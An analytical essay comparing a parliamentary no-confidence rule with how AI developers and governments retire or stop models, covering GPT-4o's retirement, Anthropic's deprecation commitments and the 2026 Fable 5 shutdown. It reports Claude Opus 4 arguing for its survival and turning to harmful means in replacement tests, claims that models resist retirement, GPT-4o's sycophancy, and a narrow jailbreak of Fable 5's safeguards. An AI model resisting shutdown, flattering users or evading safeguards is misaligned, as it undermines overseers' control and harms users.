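A handful of cases is too few to estimate the rule's average effect on how long governments last. Diermeier, Eraslan and Merlo (2003) tried to estimate it in *The Effects of Constitutions on Coalition Governments in Parliamentary Democracies*, using data on 255 governments in nine West European countries between 1947 and 1999. They built a mathematical model of coalition bargaining because politicians choose their partners with the constitution in mind, so they could not simply compare countries with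 and without the rule.

In the model, the head of state picks a party to form a government, and larger parties are more likely to be picked. That party chooses its partners, and together they bargain over the ministries to divide the time they expect to spend in office. A larger coalition usually lasts longer, but each member gets a smaller share of that time.

The partners can also hold out for better political conditions. They agree once the government's expected duration, *y*, reaches a threshold *y\**, which solves

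*y\** = β × E[max(*y′*, *y\**)]

Here *y′* is the expected duration if they wait one more round, E is the average over what might happen by then, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures their patience. The threshold is the value of waiting. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely in every round, and a government would last two years if formed in good conditions and one year if formed in bad ones. With β at 0.9, the threshold is about 1.64 years, so the parties refuse to form a government in bad conditions, but with β at 0.5 it falls to 0.75 years and they agree at once.

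Diermeier and colleagues let a government's expected duration depend on constitutional rules, including the constructive vote. They then found the parameter values that made the coalitions, delays and durations in their data most likely. They could then change one rule in the fitted model and work out how the parties would respond.

Their least stable system has no constructive vote and no fixed election dates. New governments must win an investiture vote, in which parliament approves them before they start, and must keep the active support of a majority afterwards. Changing this system had the following effects:

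| Change to the least stable system | Average number of attempts to form a government | Average government duration |
|---|---|---|
| Add the constructive vote | −38% | +16% |
| Drop the investiture vote | −19% | +25% |
| Do both | −43% | +43% |

The 16% gain is simulated, since no country in the data added the constructive vote and left everything else unchanged. It is also modest. Governments in Italy, which had all the features of the least stable system plus a second chamber that could dismiss them, lasted 321 days on average, so another 16% would be about seven weeks. In the model, dropping the investiture vote extends governments' time in office by more than adding the constructive vote does. The constructive vote has a larger effect on how quickly governments form than on how long they last, though faster formation was not its German drafters' main aim.

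The estimate also rests on very little experience of the rule, since only Germany had it throughout, with 24 governments, and Belgium had it from 1995. The estimated effect could therefore include anything else that set German coalitions apart. For this reason, Diermeier and colleagues' finding that the rule discourages minority governments looks suspicious. Such governments were rare in Germany, at 12% of the total, but Spain, which is not in their data, has the rule and has had many, including those of Rajoy and Sánchez. Spain's procedures ought to encourage minority governments, because a candidate who fails to get 176 votes at first can take office 48 hours later with more votes for than against, and parliament can then vote him out only if an absolute majority backs a replacement.

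The model also leaves out the parties' decision to bring down a government, which the constructive vote is meant to influence. It treats the fall as something that happens to the parties, like a scandal.

### Strong extremes and chosen endings

A later study, *Party-system polarisation, legislative institutions and cabinet survival in 28 parliamentary democracies, 1945–2019* (Bergmann, Bäck and Saalfeld, 2022), covered more countries, with data on 752 European cabinets. It used Cox models, which compare the risk that a cabinet still in office will fall at a given moment under different conditions. The study focused on cabinets that were replaced without an election, as when Sánchez succeeded Rajoy.

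Cabinets are more likely to fall this way when extreme parties are strong, but Bergmann and colleagues found that the constructive vote weakens this effect. This is the best statistical support for the rule, because it concerns the situation the rule was designed for. A general tendency of some countries towards stable government would not obviously explain it. The finding less clearly applies to AI systems, where a single company or government office often decides whether to stop a system and has no quarrelling allies to reconcile.

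The same authors were surprised to find that cabinets facing strong extremes were safer in countries where a government does not need majority support as long as no majority opposes it. This may be another way to protect a cabinet from the extremes, and it does not require anyone to name a successor.

Improta (2022), in *L'elisir di lunga vita*, also found that governments survive longer under the constructive vote, but only where the alternative was a discretionary dissolution. In research on cabinets, a discretionary dissolution usually means an ending that politicians chose, such as a walkout by a coalition partner, and not a scheduled election or the death of a prime minister. This limit makes the result more believable because a no-confidence rule cannot postpone a scheduled election. If governments under the rule had also seemed safer from such endings, something else about those countries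 would have to be responsible.

Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson, in *Government Termination and Government Stability*, propose two other measures: how many governments complete their terms, and how many parties enter or leave a government midway. They argue that the rule strengthens governments at parliament's expense, so countries that have it should see more completed terms and fewer such changes. In Spain, the result depends on the measure. Rajoy's fall in 2018 counts as a replacement without an election and Sánchez's early election in 2026 does not, but the two cases count the same when measured by completed terms, because neither government completed its term.

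### Few countries, and different party systems

Seven countries is a small number, and successful motions are rare even there. At the national level, one of two attempts has succeeded in Germany and one of six in Spain. Defenders of the rule can answer that it works mostly by deterring people from proposing motions. Hazan and Tuttnauer argue more generally that the expectation of no-confidence votes affects how parliaments work more than the votes themselves do. In June 2026, for example, Feijóo counted his votes and decided not to propose a motion. The defenders' answer is fair, but it makes the effect harder to measure, because researchers have to guess how many motions would have passed under an ordinary rule.

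Adding more governments to the data does not fully solve this problem. A study of 752 cabinets still covers only a few constitutions with the rule, and cabinets in the same country share its parties, electoral system and habits.

Those party systems may explain much of the stability. In data from Diermeier and colleagues, German governments lasted 727 days on average. Governments lasted longer in four countries without the constructive vote: the Netherlands (810 days), Iceland (802), Norway (755) and Sweden (740).

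Belgium shows that a country can also have the rule and lose its stability. Its reform, which took effect in 1995, came close to the experiment in the last row of the table above. Belgium adopted the constructive vote and dropped the investiture vote, though it also took away the upper chamber's power to dismiss governments. The next three governments each lasted about four years, compared with an earlier average of well under two. Then, between the end of 2007 and the spring of 2010, Belgium went through four cabinets, and after the 2010 election the parties needed 541 days to form another. The rule was still in place, but the quarrel between Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties had grown worse, and parties can bring down a coalition by leaving it, without a no-confidence vote.

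Countries do not adopt the rule at random. Germany adopted it after the Weimar Republic, and Belgium did so because it wanted steadier governments. If troubled countries are more likely to adopt the rule, a simple comparison with other countries will understate its effect. If countries adopt it together with other reforms, as Germany and Belgium did, the comparison may mix the effects of those reforms with the rule's. Researchers could learn more from a larger number of reforms, and more may be coming. Lento and Hazan's *The vote of no confidence* (2022), which supplied the framework for Improta's study, finds that parliamentary democracies are making it procedurally harder to bring governments down.

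The rule probably makes governments somewhat harder to replace between elections, especially where extreme parties are strong. The evidence does not support a precise estimate of the effect, but Belgium's record suggests that it is small compared with the influence of the parties themselves.

### Staying in office without governing

Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson conclude by cautioning that governments can be stable without being effective. Sánchez's last year illustrates this. Junts, whose votes had given him his second full term in 2023, announced in October 2025 that it would no longer support his legislation. By then the Congress had passed no budget for 2024 or 2025, and the 2023 budget had rolled over each time. He remained in office for another year, until the defeat on housing, and anyone measuring stability would count that year as a success.

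The constructive vote was only part of the reason for the deadlock. An ordinary rule would not have given Sánchez a majority for his budgets or made Junts and Vox partners. If his government had fallen in June, he would probably have stayed on as caretaker until an election, with even less authority to act. A defender of the constructive vote could add that Spain kept a government with full powers in the meantime, and that the deadlock ended as it should, with an election.

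This defence works best when the wait for an election is short. Under an ordinary rule, opponents who agreed only that Sánchez should go might have forced an election in the summer. Under the constructive rule they had to wait for him to call one, and he could have waited until the regular election in 2027. As in Germany in 1972, a leader who had lost the majority controlled the timing, and such leaders are seldom the best judges of when to hold an election.

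Length of service is an even poorer measure of success for an AI system than for a government. A government that cannot pass laws mostly leaves things as they are, whereas a hospital model that misses strokes keeps missing them as long as it stays in use.

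## Retired by the developer: GPT-4o and older Claude models

An AI developer can retire a model without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI did so twice with GPT-4o, which many people used every day in ChatGPT. Both times the company had a newer model ready, and users protested that it was no replacement.

### Removed, restored and removed again

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) points out that users had no notice period. But OpenAI did name successors. Its release notes matched each old model with the "closest GPT-5 equivalent", which ChatGPT would use when users reopened old conversations.

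The next day, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. He said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying user could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January, 15 days before it took effect on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. The company said it had restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and liked the model's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic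 ChatGPT sounded. It added that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates how many people wanted the model. Free users could not select it, and ChatGPT kept moving subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign, describes a petition that made this objection at the time. If only one user in twenty could choose GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small minority, but OpenAI decided which model people saw first and then cited the resulting usage as a reason to retire GPT-4o.

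### Who decides that a replacement is good enough

A successor rule might have allowed both retirements, since GPT-5 was ready in August and GPT-5.2 in February. The outcome would depend on who had to approve the replacement models, which OpenAI approved itself.

Many protesters denied that the newer models replaced GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent, and 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model. Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who use it. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that used the campaign's hashtag, so they don't measure how common this view was among all users.

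Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, including businesses that had built their routines around its quirks, and 27% expressed personal attachment. About 52% of posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that described lost choice more mildly or not at all, though the 52% figure is based on only 31 posts. Lai concludes that how a company makes a change can matter as much as the model it introduces.

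If that is right, advance notice should have calmed the protest in 2026, but Wu's count of posts peaked around the February retirement. Two weeks may have been too short, especially after Altman had promised plenty of notice.

Independent testing might not have settled the argument either. Users complained that the newer models were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the newer ones had lost empathy. An outside tester could therefore approve a successor even if the people who have to use it reject it.

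In the Bundestag, the members who remove a chancellor also decide whether the successor is acceptable, and the outvoted minority has to accept the result. ChatGPT's users had no vote, but they could cancel their subscriptions or complain, and complaining worked once. If all users had voted in February, they might well have supported OpenAI's decision, because nearly all of them were using other models.

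### The case for removing GPT-4o sooner

Other people blamed serious harm on much the same warmth that protesters wanted to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse even plainly dangerous decisions. That November, plaintiffs in seven California lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions. They also claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, Fortune (2025) reported. They say the company designed the model to make users emotionally reliant through memory, simulated empathy and excessive agreement, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). By February 2026 a California judge had decided to combine 13 such cases, but no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

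OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits. But a Wall Street Journal report, summarised by The Decoder, said that officials had told internal meetings they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. If so, the protest of August 2025 kept a model that worried OpenAI in use for another six months.

OpenAI did reduce the risk during that time. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This moved the riskiest conversations off GPT-4o while keeping it available for the rest. Some users objected to this too, because OpenAI was replacing their chosen model without asking them.

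The lawsuits also show a problem with letting users decide whether a successor is equivalent. If GPT-4o's agreeable manner made people dependent on it, a successor similar enough to satisfy them could do the same, and they would judge a safer one not equivalent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

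A company could take this reasoning too far and dismiss any complaint as a symptom. Some protesters relied on GPT-4o for ordinary work. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially excluded or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

A model can also harm people who never use it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit that a woman filed against OpenAI in April 2026. She alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. A vote among users on whether to keep the model would have left her out.

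### A notice, a date and a recommended replacement

After February 2026, GPT-4o was still available through OpenAI's API, which lets a customer's program send a request to a model by name and receive its answer.

For each API retirement, OpenAI publishes the date of the notice, the shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models can get as little as two weeks. The company can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

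GPT-4o has several versions, which OpenAI has retired from the API at different times. The table combines OpenAI's current list with an earlier one, *Deprecations*, from August 2026.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
| May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-sol |
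| August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |

The last entry comes fairly close to a successor rule. OpenAI has named a successor, and customers have three months to try it while GPT-4o still works. But nobody independent has vetted the successor for customers' purposes. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch.

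The shutdown will also go ahead whatever problems customers find with the replacement. A clinic that uses GPT-4o to draft letters might discover in December that gpt-6-luna garbles the dosages, but it would still lose GPT-4o on 14 January. Under Article 67, by contrast, a chancellor stays in office if the proposed successor does not win the votes of a majority of the Bundestag's members.

The notice is also three months shorter than OpenAI's minimum for generally available models. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the January shutdown came "without required notice." OpenAI cites no safety or compliance reason in its list. The same deadline applies to GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, so a concern about GPT-4o alone is an unlikely explanation.

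It is hard to tell how OpenAI picks the replacements. It recommends a "sol" model to customers leaving GPT-5 and a "luna" model to those leaving GPT-5 nano, the smallest of that family. It also recommends a "sol" model to customers leaving the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but a "luna" model to those leaving the August and November 2024 versions. A light model from late 2026 may well beat GPT-4o at most tasks, but customers have to test it to find out.

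Recommendations can also change before the shutdown date. In June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December. A forum thread, *Clarification needed*, gives the recommended replacement at that time as gpt-5.5. The recommendation had changed to gpt-5.6-sol by August and to gpt-6.1-sol by November, so a customer who had tested gpt-5.5 would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. A replacement may not last long, either. OpenAI shut down gpt-5.1-chat-latest in July 2026, five months after shutting down the version of GPT-4o that it was meant to replace.

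Some models have no named successor. OpenAI withdrew its video model, Sora 2, from the API in September 2026 and put only dashes in the replacement column. The entry in that column for a preview of a cybersecurity model is "The most capable cyber model available to you."

Some customers have asked for something like a successor rule. A forum thread from autumn 2026 is titled "Please Do Not Deprecate GPT-4.1 Until There Is a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". OpenAI's Ted Sanders had explained in April 2025 that such a replacement is hard to guarantee because any new model will do worse at some uses, especially where customers have fitted their instructions to the old model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that if most developers moved happily, it might make sense to retire the old model.

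Sanders's test would be stricter than a fixed date because the developer would have to keep the old model until most customers had found the new one acceptable. A rule that no customer may be worse off would be much stricter still, and probably no model could meet it. But Sanders's test would not protect a clinic with an unusual task if most other customers were satisfied.

### Anthropic's promises to retired models

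Anthropic retires models from its API on similar terms, with a recommended replacement and at least 60 days' notice. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it also promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily internally from then on.

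Anthropic also promises to interview each model it retires about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it does not promise to act on those preferences.

The company gives four reasons. Users lose a model they value, and researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no alternative. Anthropic hopes to reduce this risk through training and by making retirement less threatening to the models.

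Under a successor rule, a deployer would have to keep the old model running while testing a named replacement, and would need to keep the old model away from the vetting.

Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement, but they included requests for the company to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

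Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Even after retirement, the company kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

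Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise the same for other models. Between February and November 2026, it retired seven more models from its API, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. A developer would face a similar cost whenever a successor rule required it to keep an old model running.

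In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. He added that Anthropic still had to find practical ways to keep earlier models accessible.

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026), writing on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement. Newer models object less, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. The evidence includes models' own statements, and Anthropic cautions that the setting of an interview can bias what a model says.

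If Starlight is right, developers have a reason to keep a model running for its own sake, however good its replacement is. The constructive vote, by contrast, protects a chancellor only so that the country has a government. Once a successor has a majority, the old chancellor has no further claim to the job.

### Why kept weights make a retirement reversible

To run a model, a company loads its weights onto chips that process users' requests. Retiring the model frees those chips for other uses, and the company can store the weights at little cost and load them again later. If it deletes the weights, it cannot get the same model back, because even repeating the training would produce a somewhat different one.

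GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT within days in August 2025. OpenAI had the weights and was still running the model for API customers. Anthropic could likewise restore the two Claude models it had withdrawn on a government order in June 2026. A model that has been off for years would probably take longer to bring back, since the software around it changes. The latest version of Anthropic's API, for instance, rejects some settings that older programs used.

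Keeping a retired model's weights weakens the case for requiring a successor before retirement. One reason for that requirement is that the developer may be wrong about the replacement, and a developer that still has the old weights can correct the mistake, though it cannot undo the harm done in the meantime. Stored weights also cannot fill a sudden gap, so a hospital that loses its scan-sorting model still needs a fallback the same day.

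Users also depend on the developer's willingness to bring a model back. Protesters persuaded OpenAI in August 2025 but not in February 2026. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and the campaign's demands had become more modest. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group had asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

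If OpenAI promised not to delete the weights, it could still restore GPT-4o or keep it switched off. Publishing the weights would be irreversible, because OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies. If the harm alleged in the lawsuits is real, nobody could then stop it by withdrawing the model. The coalition argues that publication is safe because OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low-risk in 2024 for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. None of those categories covers emotional dependence, which is central to the lawsuits.

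## Stopped by government order: Anthropic's models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to retire GPT-4o and the older Claude models. In 2026 the US government twice took that choice away from Anthropic. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using any Claude model, and the military needed seven months to comply. In June an export control order forced the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline in a single evening.

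### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked apparent requests for help with cyberattacks.

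At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Americans could legally have kept using them. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

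The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. The government restricted who could use the models but never told Anthropic to shut them down, so a successor rule that covered only shutdown orders would not have applied.

### A security risk or a narrow finding

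The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Other companies had also warned the Commerce Department, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

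David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, defended the order in a post that Willing quotes in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (2026). He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's cyber abilities would get them. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon that needed regulation.

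Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between universal and narrow jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, while a narrow one unlocks one specific behaviour. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic later tried the examples from the Amazon report on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

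If those tests are accurate, the examples in the report gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and Sacks was worried about what else people might extract from a stronger model after bypassing its guardrails. Anthropic responds that getting past one safeguard does not disable the rest. Outsiders can hardly judge who is right, because the letter gave no details of the security concern. By the time Anthropic switched the models off, it had received only verbal evidence.

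Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said that this order did not meet those standards, and that no developer could launch a new model if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way.

The administration may have asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily before issuing the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that it did, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the dispute over military use that had begun months earlier. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the order targeted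 Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

### What customers still had on Friday night

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the most recent of its less powerful models. Since the launch, Anthropic had already been using Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for questions on some sensitive topics that Fable 5 would not answer.

The changeover was still abrupt. The State of AI, a little-known industry site, reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to a weaker model. It also says that paying business customers lost access at the same time as free users, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services stopped offering the models. If that is right, an agent halfway through a task stopped there, though its owner could start again with Opus 4.8 minutes later.

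Resuming work was harder for some companies. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool that called the two models, including tools that switch automatically to the latest version. It also advised them to check their validation procedures, promises to customers and industry rules before sending that work to Opus 4.8. Those checks could have taken months for a hospital that used Fable 5 to sort scans.

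It is less clear who was hurt. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it, and that all of this had stopped. He did not name a hospital or describe any harm to patients. Organisations also do all three before they depend on a system. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European AI research group, warned that hospitals, energy providers and banks could in future lose necessary services at the whim of the US government.

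No losses have been documented because people had had Fable 5 for only three days when the order came. Although Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, hardly any of them could have rebuilt a business around it, dismissed the staff it replaced or forgotten how to do the work without it in that time. The same order a year later could have done far more damage.

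The organisations with access to Mythos 5 may have lost more than ordinary users did, because they were using it to find weaknesses in important software before attackers could. But Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected partners in April, and the order did not name it. Any partner that could still use Mythos Preview had a closer substitute than Opus 4.8.

### Whether Opus 4.8 would have counted

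A successor rule in force on 12 June would have changed nothing if it accepted a fallback as the successor. Opus 4.8 was tested, in public use and already connected as Fable 5's substitute, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter at the same time.

Under the strict version, whether Opus 4.8 passed would have depended on the work. It could write emails and summarise documents well enough, but customers who had paid for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do their work would have said that no replacement existed, as GPT-4o's users did. If their view had counted, Fable 5 would have had to stay online.

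The strict version also has a deeper problem, because when the danger comes from the same ability that makes a model useful, a replacement that is good enough may be just as dangerous. The government objected to Fable 5 because of what its underlying model could do. Another model good enough to replace it for demanding software work would probably have had similar cyber abilities and raised the same objection.

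Fable 5's eventual successor was the same model with an additional safeguard. This took 18 days to arrange, and a strict rule would have kept the original version online throughout. That would have done little harm by Anthropic's account, but by Sacks's it would have left a powerful hacking tool within reach of anyone who learned the technique. A strict rule would have settled this disagreement in Anthropic's favour without anyone examining the evidence, because the government could not have acted even if it was right.

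If Opus 4.8 could find the same weaknesses as Fable 5, as Anthropic argued in its defence, then switching to Opus 4.8 as a fallback did not remove the risk described in the report. The government could have responded by suspending Opus 4.8 too, leaving customers who used only Anthropic's models without a fallback. A fallback protects a customer from a government order only if the order is unlikely to cover both models, which is a reason to choose a fallback from another company.

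Anthropic's main complaint was that it had not been given reasons or a fair procedure, and a successor rule would not have fixed that either. The Commerce Department could have named Opus 4.8 in its letter and still withheld its evidence. A law can provide reasons and a fair procedure without requiring a successor, as the EU's AI Act does when it lets regulators withdraw AI systems. A successor rule also guards against a majority that agrees on removal but not on a replacement, and no such majority existed here, since a single department gave the order and nobody was arguing about what should replace Fable 5.

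### The return, and a voluntary framework

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

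Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic sends those to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the restored model was worse than the original and refused basic questions about biology. A customer who had tested Fable 5 before 12 June would have had to test it again in July.

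The dispute also showed what the government could do under an officially voluntary policy. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided requiring a licence. But the government then used export controls against Anthropic and, as DW reports, asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Lawfare's article argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

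After the controls were lifted, Anthropic committed to giving government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to quickly sharing news of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft bases severity on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. With an agreed scale, a government could say in advance how serious a finding must be before it stops a model, a threshold that Anthropic and the government did not have in June.

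Reviewing a model before release has an advantage over stopping it afterwards, because nobody depends on it yet, so nobody needs a replacement. But prior review does not remove the need for a power to stop models already in use. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the report that led to the order appeared within three days of the launch.

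### February: Claude and the Pentagon

The earlier dispute concerned systems that people had come to depend on. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports there, and sources told CBS News that the military was using it in the war on Iran.

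Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to back down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the two penalties he threatened. One was to exclude the company from government work by declaring it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a security risk.

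Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later and said the six months would allow a "seamless transition" to another service. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

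The Pentagon also feared a shutdown it did not control. In a March memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic could do neither, because it handed over a finished model and had no access to it afterwards. The government's lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 for everyone in an evening because it controlled access to the model.

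### Civilian agencies stopped within days

The February order gave some agencies time to phase out Anthropic's models, but most civilian agencies got no transition period, and several acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff had also lost access.

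Some agencies began looking for a replacement only after the order. On 2 March, three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." The agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. Stopping the tool there meant stopping the work too, which a fallback is supposed to prevent.

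The order also disrupted companies that sold services to the government. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and that workflows were in disarray. Anthropic said more than 100 worried business customers had contacted it with questions. But one partner with a contract at the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model, so at least some of the work could move quickly. These accounts come from Anthropic and its allies in the lawsuit, and none of them measures harm to the public.

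A successor rule would have made the most difference at these agencies. Their only deadline was the president's, and the government never showed that Claude posed an urgent danger to them. Even the looser version would have required the health department to find its alternatives before disabling Claude. For office work such as drafting and summarising, the delay would probably have lasted weeks, since other companies already sold suitable models.

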